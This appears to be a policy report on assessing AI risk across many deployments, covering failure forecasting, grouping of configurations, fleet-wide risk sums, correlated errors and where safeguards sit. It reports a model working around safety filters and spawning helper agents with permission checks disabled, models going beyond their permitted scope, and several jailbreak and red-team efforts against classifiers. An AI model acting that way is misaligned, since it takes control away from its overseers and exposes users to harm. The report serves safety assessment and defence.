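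Much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and larger deployments are likely to include queries with even higher ones. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues draw on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and assume that −ln p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

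For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.5%, then −ln p falls from 6.91 to 5.30, a factor of 0.77. Applying the same factor again gives a threshold of 1.7% for one query in 10,000, and three more steps give 16% for one query in 10 million. On a day with 10 million requests, the developer could expect the worst one to have about a one in six chance of producing the bad answer.

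Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries rather than only the most extreme ones.

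A second experiment is closer to the problem of many configurations. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. From a small sample of these system prompts, they forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned answer under the worst one. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

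The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in volume. Going from 3,000 tests to a day of traffic at 10 million requests is about a 3,300-fold increase, and going to a year of that traffic is about a millionfold increase.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. It can forecast the effect of many more requests of a familiar kind, but not the effect of attackers changing their approach or customers finding new uses for the model.

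### Tests built from real traffic

Jones and colleagues suggest taking tests from past use or a small beta trial so that they resemble real requests. A developer could sample stored conversations from each group of deployments, remove personal details, and replay them to a new model with the original system prompt and simulated tools. These tests would include the vague and badly typed requests that real users send, and would be harder for a model to recognise as tests. This matters because AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, as Anthropic warns in its policy.

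When testers replay a conversation with a new model, the user's second message may make no sense because it was a reply to the old model's answer. Testers can avoid this by replaying the conversation up to a chosen point and judging only the model's next action. They can also have another model play the user, but this makes the test less realistic. For an agent like the bank's, they also need a working copy of the software it edits.

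Some deployments have no stored conversations to replay, such as the hospital's triage assistant if the hospital has zero data retention. The developer could use conversations from another hospital, but only by assuming that the two are alike, which is what the tests were supposed to check.

Past traffic also contains few serious attempts to build weapons, and it can't include uses that require a more capable model. Traffic-based tests are therefore best for finding everyday failures, and testing for misuse still requires people who try to cause harm.

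### How engineers argue for a family of products

Engineers have a similar grouping problem when they make a *product line*, a set of products with a shared core and different options. A company might sell one brake controller for a small car, a family car and a van. It can argue once that the core is safe and state the conditions under which the argument holds, such as a maximum vehicle weight. For each option, such as a different sensor, it adds a shorter argument that the option is safe and meets those conditions. The safety case for the van combines the core argument, the arguments for the van's options and a check that the options work together.

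This approach fails if someone overlooks a condition. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after a numerical conversion failed in its software. The conversion failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. Tests based on Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the fault, because none of those flights was fast enough to trigger it.

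In a product-line safety case for an AI developer, the core is the model plus its default safeguards, and the system prompt, scaffold and tools are options. The argument for the core might be that no user can get weapons help as long as the filters check every request. Anthropic's human feedback platforms did not meet that condition for almost a year. Under a product-line safety case, someone would have had to check the condition for each deployment.

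Engineers can trace how a new sensor might affect a brake controller because the controller receives sensor data through a limited number of defined signals. A language model receives its system prompt, memory and tool outputs as one stream of text, and any part may influence any behaviour. AI developers therefore can't rely on separate arguments for each option as heavily as brake engineers do, and have to test more combinations.

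### What an appropriate justification should contain

A good justification would let an outsider judge whether a test of one member of a group is evidence about the others. If a developer wanted to assess triage assistants at 200 hospitals together, it should state:

- the risk the group is for, here a misjudged level of urgency, since the same group may be wrong for biological misuse
- which settings must be the same (the model version, read-only access to records, a nurse who decides every case) and which may differ (the triage protocol, the size of the hospital)
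- why the permitted differences should not matter, with evidence, such as similar error rates under five very different protocols
- which hospitals' configurations it tested, how it chose them, and the result for each one as well as the average
- the correlation it assumed and the limit on the failure rate that follows
- what would remove a hospital from the group, such as letting the assistant order tests or using it mainly for children.

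Testing gives stronger evidence about a group of configurations if the developer chooses members that differ as much as possible. If the assistant performs equally well in a small rural hospital and a large city one, it will probably perform as well in hospitals that fall between them in size and setting. The same result from two similar city hospitals would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the group.

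The same list works for the groups of models in Anthropic's clause, with differences in training replacing differences in settings. Two models may have similar knowledge of biology but refuse harmful requests at different rates. A developer could then assess their knowledge together but would need to assess their behavior separately.

### How a wrong grouping shows

If configurations are grouped correctly, their results should differ only by chance. Suppose the developer expects the assistant to misjudge 2% of cases and runs 300 tests in each of four hospitals' configurations. Each configuration should produce about 6 mistakes, usually between 2 and 10. If three of them produce 6 and the fourth produces 18, the fourth almost certainly does not belong in the group. The average error rate across all four would be only 3%, so reporting just the average would hide the problem.

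A developer may also discover that it grouped configurations wrongly when it changes a setting it had called irrelevant and the results change. After release, the first sign of a wrong grouping may be complaints from one kind of hospital.

This comparison does not work for failures so rare that every configuration scores zero. The developer then needs measures that vary even when no test fails, such as how often the model refuses borderline requests. An especially useful measure is the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the failure. Two configurations might both pass 300 tests even though the worst query has a 0.1% chance of producing the failure in one and a 5% chance in the other. The developer should then assess the two separately.

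## Assessing risk in a common form and adding it up

Test results from different deployments are hard to compare. The hospital may count misjudged cases per thousand patients, the bank may count faulty code changes per month, and the team running the in-house agent may write a paragraph saying it has seen no problems. If they all reported risk in the same form and units, the developer could compare the deployments and add up the risk across all of them.

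### What a common form can standardise

A *threat description* lists the steps that lead to a harm. In the hospital, the assistant underrates an urgent case, the nurse accepts its advice, the patient waits, and the delay harms the patient. These steps are the same in 200 hospitals, so one team can write the description for all of them, although the likelihood of each step will differ between hospitals.

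The developer can also set a severity scale. Such a scale has to rank deaths against financial losses, which is a moral choice, so the developer should make it once and publish it. Otherwise each customer will make its own choice and nobody will be able to compare the scores.

Evidence needs grades, because on a form a guess looks just like a measurement. Four grades would probably do:

- A: tests of this configuration on real or replayed cases
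- B: tests of a similar configuration, with a reason for treating the two as alike
- C: tests of the model alone
- D: expert judgement, or a customer's unverified statement

The reporting fields and their units can also be the same everywhere, but only the deployer can fill in some of them, mostly those about context (C in the formula from Vishwarupe and colleagues). A developer doesn't know how many patients a hospital sees or whether the next emergency department is ten minutes or two hours away, so the hospital has to report its own exposure, oversight and likely consequences.

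### Four published models

NIST is writing *control overlays* for AI. A control is a security measure, such as a rule about who may change a system's settings. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue lists controls for information systems in general, and an overlay adapts that list to one type of use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The triage assistant would come under the first and the bank's coding agent under the third.

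The overlays are designed to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they address the theft of patient records much better than a mistaken assessment of chest pain. By October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no complete overlay, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has a rule that federal agencies must follow. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. For each such use, an agency must:

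- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

The impact assessment covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. An agency that can't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and renews it each year.

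Two of OMB's provisions would suit a large fleet. Agencies should streamline approvals for uses with closely related contexts and similar risks, which is a form of grouping. An agency without access to a vendor's model must also test it another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the answers, which a hospital could do too.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on how and when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and how to document the results. It lets organisations choose their own scales, so two hospitals could both follow it and produce assessments that nobody can add together.

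The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice starts its risk assessment from the model. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that signs the safety and security chapter identifies severe risks and writes scenarios for each. It then analyses each risk using the five methods listed in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): gathering model-independent information, evaluating the model, modelling the risk, estimating it and monitoring after release. Before deployment, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable.

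Risk modelling means breaking a scenario into steps and estimating each one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a pathogen from a developer's models. The filters miss one attempt in 100, one in 100 of the people who get through has the skill to use the answer, and one in 100 of those goes on to cause an outbreak. The expected number of outbreaks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the exercise is still useful because it shows which facts about a deployment affect the risk. For example, if the filters were off everywhere, the expected number of outbreaks would rise a hundredfold.

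Although the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes a principle of "contextual" risk assessment, the chapter applies to models, not to the systems people build with them, so a signatory could cover all 200 hospitals in one analysis. The American approach would require an assessment of the use itself, which catches local problems but could miss a fault common to all the hospitals. A safety framework needs to assess both the model and its uses.

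### What happened when US agencies had to comply

Of these four models, OMB's has the best public record of compliance. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the public inventories for 2025, which list more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, including summarising clinical data, according to GovExec (2026).

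More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* covered all 445 high-impact uses, in operation or not, and found a completed impact assessment for 37, one in progress for 91, and no statement for 317. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the work. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses by the time FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* appeared.

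The weakest point seems to be deciding which uses need the full assessment. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy removed the label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products, which exempted both uses from the requirements.

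Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they belonged to categories that OMB presumes are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

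Whether the triage assistant counts as high-impact is arguable under this wording. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* notes that OMB's examples of high-impact health uses include "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment". But a federal hospital could argue that the assistant is not the principal basis for any decision, because a nurse decides every case. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which weakens this argument but doesn't rule it out. A developer could avoid much of the problem by requiring a short form for every deployment or group, and a longer one whenever certain facts hold, such as access to patients or the ability to run commands. Those facts are harder to dispute than how much an answer influenced a nurse.

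### One form for two deployments

The form below uses scales that rise by factors of ten. Severity level 3 is a serious injury or a loss of $1 million, level 4 is one death or $10 million, and level 5 is ten deaths or $100 million. Likelihood level 2 means once a century, level 3 once a decade and level 4 once a year. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Hospital triage assistant | Bank's coding agent |
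|---|---|---|
| Harm | An urgent patient waits too long and dies | A faulty change corrupts customers' payments |
| Exposure | 60,000 cases a year | 5,000 code changes a year |
| Model makes a serious error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human check misses it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Missed error causes the harm | 1 in 60 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected frequency | Once in ten years | Once in ten years |
| Severity + likelihood | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
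| Evidence for the model's error rate | C, tests of the original model | A, a year of reviewed changes |
| Evidence for the human check | D, the hospital's estimate | A, deliberately planted errors |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Mostly, from backups |
| When would anyone notice? | Perhaps never, since the patient was already ill | Within hours |
| Shared components | Model, filters and a scaffold used in 200 hospitals | Model and filters |

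The score is the sum of the two levels because both scales are logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as much expected harm. Many risk forms multiply the levels instead, which can rank risks incorrectly. A level 5 harm once in a thousand years and a level 3 harm once a decade both cost $100,000 a year on average, but multiplying gives them scores of 5 and 9.

Both deployments score 7, but the bank's score is much more reliable. The hospital only assumes that nurses catch nine errors in ten. If they caught only half, they would miss 30 errors a year instead of six, and there would be a death every two years instead of every ten. The bank would also discover a bad estimate quickly, whereas the hospital might attribute the extra deaths to illness.

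Each form also covers only one deployment, so none shows the total harm. If all 200 hospitals have the same figures, the assistant causes about 20 deaths a year.

Neither column covers biological misuse. The developer should assess that risk once for the whole fleet, starting with the deployment that has the weakest filters.

### Will people just tick boxes?

People have an incentive to fill in a common form well enough to get approval, whether or not they learn anything from it. The federal record gives some support to this worry. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still under development and the independent review as not completed. Forms also direct attention to the harms they list. If the form has no field about children, an assessor may never check whether the hospital's assistant judges them correctly.

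But Brookings could count missing safeguards and changed labels only because agencies had to answer the same questions on a public form. Some agencies also changed what they were doing. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. Some of these changes may have been made mainly to escape the requirements, but a system that really has returned to testing no longer affects veterans.

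In practice, the alternative to these forms is often no assessment, as with Anthropic's feedback platforms, so the objection is mainly a reason to check the forms. An auditor could pick 20 at random and repeat one measurement from each, such as the share of planted errors that nurses catch. Each form could also have a field for any worries the assessor has that the other fields don't cover. If none of 10,000 forms leads to a refusal or a change, the developer is probably collecting signatures and learning little about risk.

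### Adding up the fleet

For a fleet of deployments, the expected harm in a year is

H = Σ eᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

where eᵢ is the exposure of deployment i (the number of times people use it in a year), pᵢ is the chance that one use causes the harm, and sᵢ is the severity. In the hospital, p is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/60, or 1 in 600,000. Multiplied by 60,000 cases, this gives 0.1 deaths a year. The sum is useful for deciding where to spend effort, because a small reduction in errors at 200 hospitals can prevent more harm than a large one at a single bank.

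The sum remains correct when failures are connected, but it then hides how bad a single year can be. Take an invented fleet of 10,000 deployments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident in any year. The expected number of incidents is one a year. If the deployments fail independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Two or three incidents in a year would be unremarkable, but the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

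Now suppose that all the risk comes from one fault in the model, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given year and causes an incident in every deployment when it does. Each deployment has the same risk as before, and the average is still one incident a year. But almost every year has no incidents, and about one year in 10,000 has 10,000 of them. Reliability engineers call this kind of failure a *common-cause failure*. In practice only some of the risk is shared, so the middle column of the table assumes that a shared fault accounts for a tenth of each deployment's risk.

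| | No shared fault | Shared fault causes 10% of the risk | Shared fault causes all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 63% | 59% | 0.01% |
| Chance that every deployment fails in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of yearly incidents | 1 | 32 | 100 |

The last row follows from a standard formula for the variance of N deployments that each fail with probability p and have a correlation of ρ between them:

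variance = N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 deployments, a correlation of 0.1 between them makes the variance about 1,000 times larger than if they were independent. The same kind of correlation made 3,000 tests only as informative as 97 independent ones.

A policy that limits only the average number of incidents would treat all three fleets as equally safe, so it also needs a limit on the chance that more than a given number of deployments fail together. The harm may also grow faster than the number of incidents. When one hospital's triage breaks down, its neighbours can take some of the patients, but not if their own triage has broken down too.

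A developer also cannot rely on the absence of past faults. It would take about 300 years without a shared fault to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one is below 1%.

### Finding the shared parts

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same problem for financial firms. If each agent has its own model, faults stay local and average out as the fleet grows, but a fault in a shared foundation model reaches every agent, and adding agents does not dilute it. The paper argues that redundancy, detection and the ability to undo actions reduce only the local part of the risk, and that the shared part falls only if the fault is prevented structurally. Its numbers are illustrative, so they do not show how large the shared part is. The claim about detection may be too strong for slow harms, since an alarm at one hospital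 can warn the other 199 if someone passes it on.

Insurers have reason to look for such faults, because one could bring thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes a single point of failure, such as dependence on a few model providers, from an outside event that affects many separate deployments, such as a *jailbreak* (a prompt that defeats safeguards) that works on every model. It treats harmful interactions between different companies' agents separately. The bank's agent could cause this kind of harm even if every model involved worked as designed.

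Buying from different vendors may not reduce risk if their products run on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes a threat of legal action for a filed lawsuit, leading several insurers to make the same error at once. But with a shared model, one correction fixes the error for everyone who adopts the new version, and users split the development costs.

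A developer can put shared faults into the sum by adding a term for each shared component:

H = Σ eᵢ pᵢ sᵢ + Σ qₖ Lₖ

Here qₖ is the yearly chance that component k has a serious fault, and Lₖ is the total harm across all the deployments it reaches. The pᵢ must leave out incidents that the shared fault causes, or the sum will count them twice. Suppose the hospitals' scaffold has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that would cause one extra death at each of the 200 hospitals. On average, this adds two deaths a year to the 20 from ordinary errors, but in the year the fault happens it kills 200 people. The developer should therefore publish the largest Lₖ alongside the total.

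### How often language models make the same mistakes

Before large language models became common, economists and computer scientists studied a related problem called *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing a hiring algorithm can leave firms worse off, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. Firms that judge separately make different mistakes, so one can hire a good applicant whom another overlooked. Later work examined *systemic exclusion*, in which every employer rejects the same person.

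In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for company and architecture. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the share that coincide.

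In a hiring simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Random selection is an extreme comparison, since even careful human recruiters would all reject applicants who suit none of the jobs. The simulation still shows that firms choosing randomly among existing models are far from judging applicants independently.

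Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake. If the model grading the triage assistant's tests makes the same mistakes about chest pain as the assistant, even grade A evidence could be wrong.

Forecasting experiments give higher correlations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference means little because there were only 50 questions, but the extra nine agents did not help much.

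*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between companies. Part of this correlation arises because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who all answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Some models may also have seen the answers in training.

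*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges this whole line of measurement on the grounds that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the HELM and Hugging Face data shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests the opposite. They have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed to have almost no excess correlation when studied alone, but it appeared once the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

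When adding up risk across a fleet, the developer should use the rate at which assistants fail together, without adjusting for how hard the cases are. If 200 assistants misjudge the same unusual kind of chest pain, patients come to harm whether the cause is a shared bias or a hard case. The adjusted rate can help the developer decide whether to pay for a second model, since another model will probably fail on the same cases if they are hard.

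Market simulations suggest that diversity has limits of this kind. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices strayed five to seven times further from their correct values when language model agents traded on deliberately misleading information than when only random traders took part. The paper attributes this mainly to assumptions the models share, and adding models from more providers did not remove them. Real markets could dampen or amplify the effect. The paper recommends auditing correlations across whole populations of models as well as evaluating each model.

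A developer could run such an audit on its own fleet by giving the same 500 difficult cases to the assistants at 20 randomly chosen hospitals. If each assistant fails on 10 cases and the failures are independent, there will be almost no case on which more than three or four of them fail. If all 20 fail on the same 10 cases, the hospitals' separate protocols and fine-tuning give no protection against a shared fault.

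## Setting safeguards that hold in every configuration

Deployments can share safeguards too. If they all rely on the same filter, any fault or repair affects all of them. How reliable a safeguard is across deployments depends mostly on where it is in the system, because that determines who can weaken it and whether it keeps working when the rest of the configuration changes.

### Four places a safeguard can sit

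Training puts refusals into the model's weights. The developer runs filters at its *interface*, the servers that receive requests to the model. A cloud platform can add its own checks, and the deployer chooses the permissions, the approval rules and usually the system prompt.

| Where it sits | Examples | Who can weaken it | After a new scaffold | After fine-tuning | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
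| Model's training | Refusals | Anyone who can fine-tune the model; users with jailbreaks | May weaken | May disappear | A harmful answer, with no alarm |
| Developer's interface | Filters, identity checks, bans | The developer's staff | Still runs, but may see only pieces of a task | Still runs if the developer hosts the new version | A missed request may leave no trace; a filter that is off shows in traffic counts |
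| Cloud platform | Account checks, network rules | The platform's staff | Still runs | Still runs if the platform hosts the new version | The platform may notice before the developer does |
| Deployer's settings | Read-only access, human approval, system prompt | The deployer, its users and sometimes the agent itself | Someone may have to rebuild them | Permissions hold; written instructions may lose their effect | An action that nobody allowed |

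Agents appear in the last row because of evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting helper agents with the permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. But a limit may not hold if the agent can switch it off. If the bank does not want its agent to release code, the release system should reject the agent's login, because an instruction in the system prompt is not enough.

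A developer can also require its safeguards to apply wherever the model runs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose special rules apply on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some customers can negotiate how long Anthropic keeps their data, but Anthropic's real-time filters still check all their traffic.

### How instructions and training change refusals

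For the same system card, Anthropic tested four models on harmful requests in seven languages, with its production filters off. It tested each model without a system prompt, as a programmer might use it, and again with the system prompt from its chat product, claude.ai. The table shows how often the models' answers helped with the harm.

| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
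|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |

Fable 5.1 did worst without a system prompt and practically tied for best with one. Anthropic's instructions cut its failures by a factor of 11, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose only from 0% to 0.34%. The hospital's vendor writes its own system prompt, so neither column measures how the triage assistant would perform. The failures are also milder than they might appear, because Anthropic grades strictly and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

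Further training can change how a model responds to requests much more than removing its filters does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% without those filters, a configuration available to approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at such work, completed 95.0%.

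On this test, nearly all the protection came from refusals in the weights, and training removed most of it. The filters could still be useful despite the half-point difference between the two Sol results, because the examples OpenAI published are plain requests, which the model refuses anyway, and filters matter most when someone has got past the refusals. The 95.0% figure comes from a developer that set out to reduce refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on triage cases has no such aim and would probably change refusals far less, but it can't know how much without testing.

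Training can improve other safety behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, when neither model had safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two have different base models, so training to stay in scope may not explain the whole difference.

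### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's argument that its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. Anthropic was mainly worried about people with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Such a person would need a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic therefore did not promise to block every harmful answer. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix, using several measures:

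- Real-time classifiers check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.
- More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when speed no longer matters.
- A bounty programme pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- When a jailbreak turns up, staff can retrain the classifiers on many variations of it.
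- Customers with a legitimate need can use the model without the real-time classifiers, after staff have checked the organisation, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security.

In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed could be easier to beat, because they are smaller and it tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

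To test its rapid response, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older half and a newer half. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, which could mean 37 to 73 days a year. That much exposure is tolerable only if attackers need steady help for weeks, so that each fix interrupts them. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from the model.

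The argument also depends on the classifiers running. Anthropic considered an outage somewhat worse than a period with a working jailbreak and expected outages to be rare. It promised to list its deployed models across products and to test whether the safeguards performed consistently. But the human feedback platforms ran without the filters starting that same month, so the challenge results, even if sound, did not apply to the configuration contractors used there.

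Anthropic's policy at the time also required it to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. Anthropic did so but kept the document confidential, so outsiders could not judge the argument for models sold through cloud providers, which may run different safeguards. Anthropic required a designated officer to reconsider the whole argument before it launched new products or new forms of access, such as fine-tuning.

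### A fixed minimum with additions

Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts to get weapons help in 9,999 deployments and is switched off in one more. The average miss rate is about 1.01%, which looks fine. But attackers can choose where to try, so the rate that matters is the highest one they can reach:

miss rate for an attacker = max(m₁, m₂, …, m₁₀₀₀₀) = 100%

Here mᵢ is the miss rate in deployment i. Improving the other 9,999 filters does not change this number. The likely harm from accidents depends on what each deployment can do.

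Every deployment should therefore have the same minimum safeguards against harms that an attacker could seek through any deployment, with further safeguards that depend on its tools, permissions, autonomy and sector. The minimum safeguards should sit at the interface, or on the platform if the platform runs the model, because customers can't remove them there and they keep working when customers change the scaffold. Refusals are a useful extra layer, but they can't serve as the minimum because fine-tuning can erase them.

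The table applies the rule to the three deployments from the start of the report.

| Condition and safeguard | Hospital triage assistant | Bank's coding agent | Agent inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always: filters on every request, a known account holder, a way to cut off access | Met | Met | Not met, since some filters are off; needs an exemption with a reason, an approver and an end date |
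| Runs code: isolated machine, limited network | Does not apply | Met | Applies; needs its own closed-off part of the computing cluster |
| Can change things: limits in software that the agent cannot edit | Does not apply, since it only reads records | Release system rejects the agent's login | Fixed cap on the size of training runs |
| Works for long periods without approval: automatic review of risky actions | Does not apply while a nurse decides every case | Applies, since an engineer sees only the finished change | Applies; spot checks are too few for overnight work |
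| Sector or setting: protection against its typical harm | Trial on the hospital's own cases | Tested backups of payment data | A person reviews code used to train the next model |
| Fine-tuned: new tests of refusals | Applies, and nobody has run them | Does not apply | Applies to each experimental variant |

The rule is strictest for the agent that the developer uses internally, the kind of deployment that safety frameworks often cover least. The hospital deployment also falls short of the rule, because nobody has checked whether the fine-tuned version still refuses dangerous requests. For automatic review, the developer should preferably use a different model from the one under review, since two copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes.

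Added safeguards work only if someone can tell when they apply, and the developer can't observe how nurses use the assistant. The developer might also only recommend a safeguard that it could require. For example, OpenAI requires individual users of its restricted cyber models to have hardware security keys. But it only "strongly" encourages customers to switch its coding agent from full access to a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen. The rule in the table would make that review compulsory.

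### Same weights, different arguments for safety

Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers. The two have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and will have looser ones in cybersecurity once the vetting programme for that field includes it. The difference matters because the model, with its safeguards off, produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox.

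The argument for Fable is that users can't use this ability. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier. If the system blocks a request, most interfaces send it to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The filters fired throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. That conclusion can't cover work the filters deliberately allow, such as searching source code for vulnerabilities.

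Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the filters. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, it got one with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. The filters can't detect what another company's model contributes, and a customer's scaffold may use several models.

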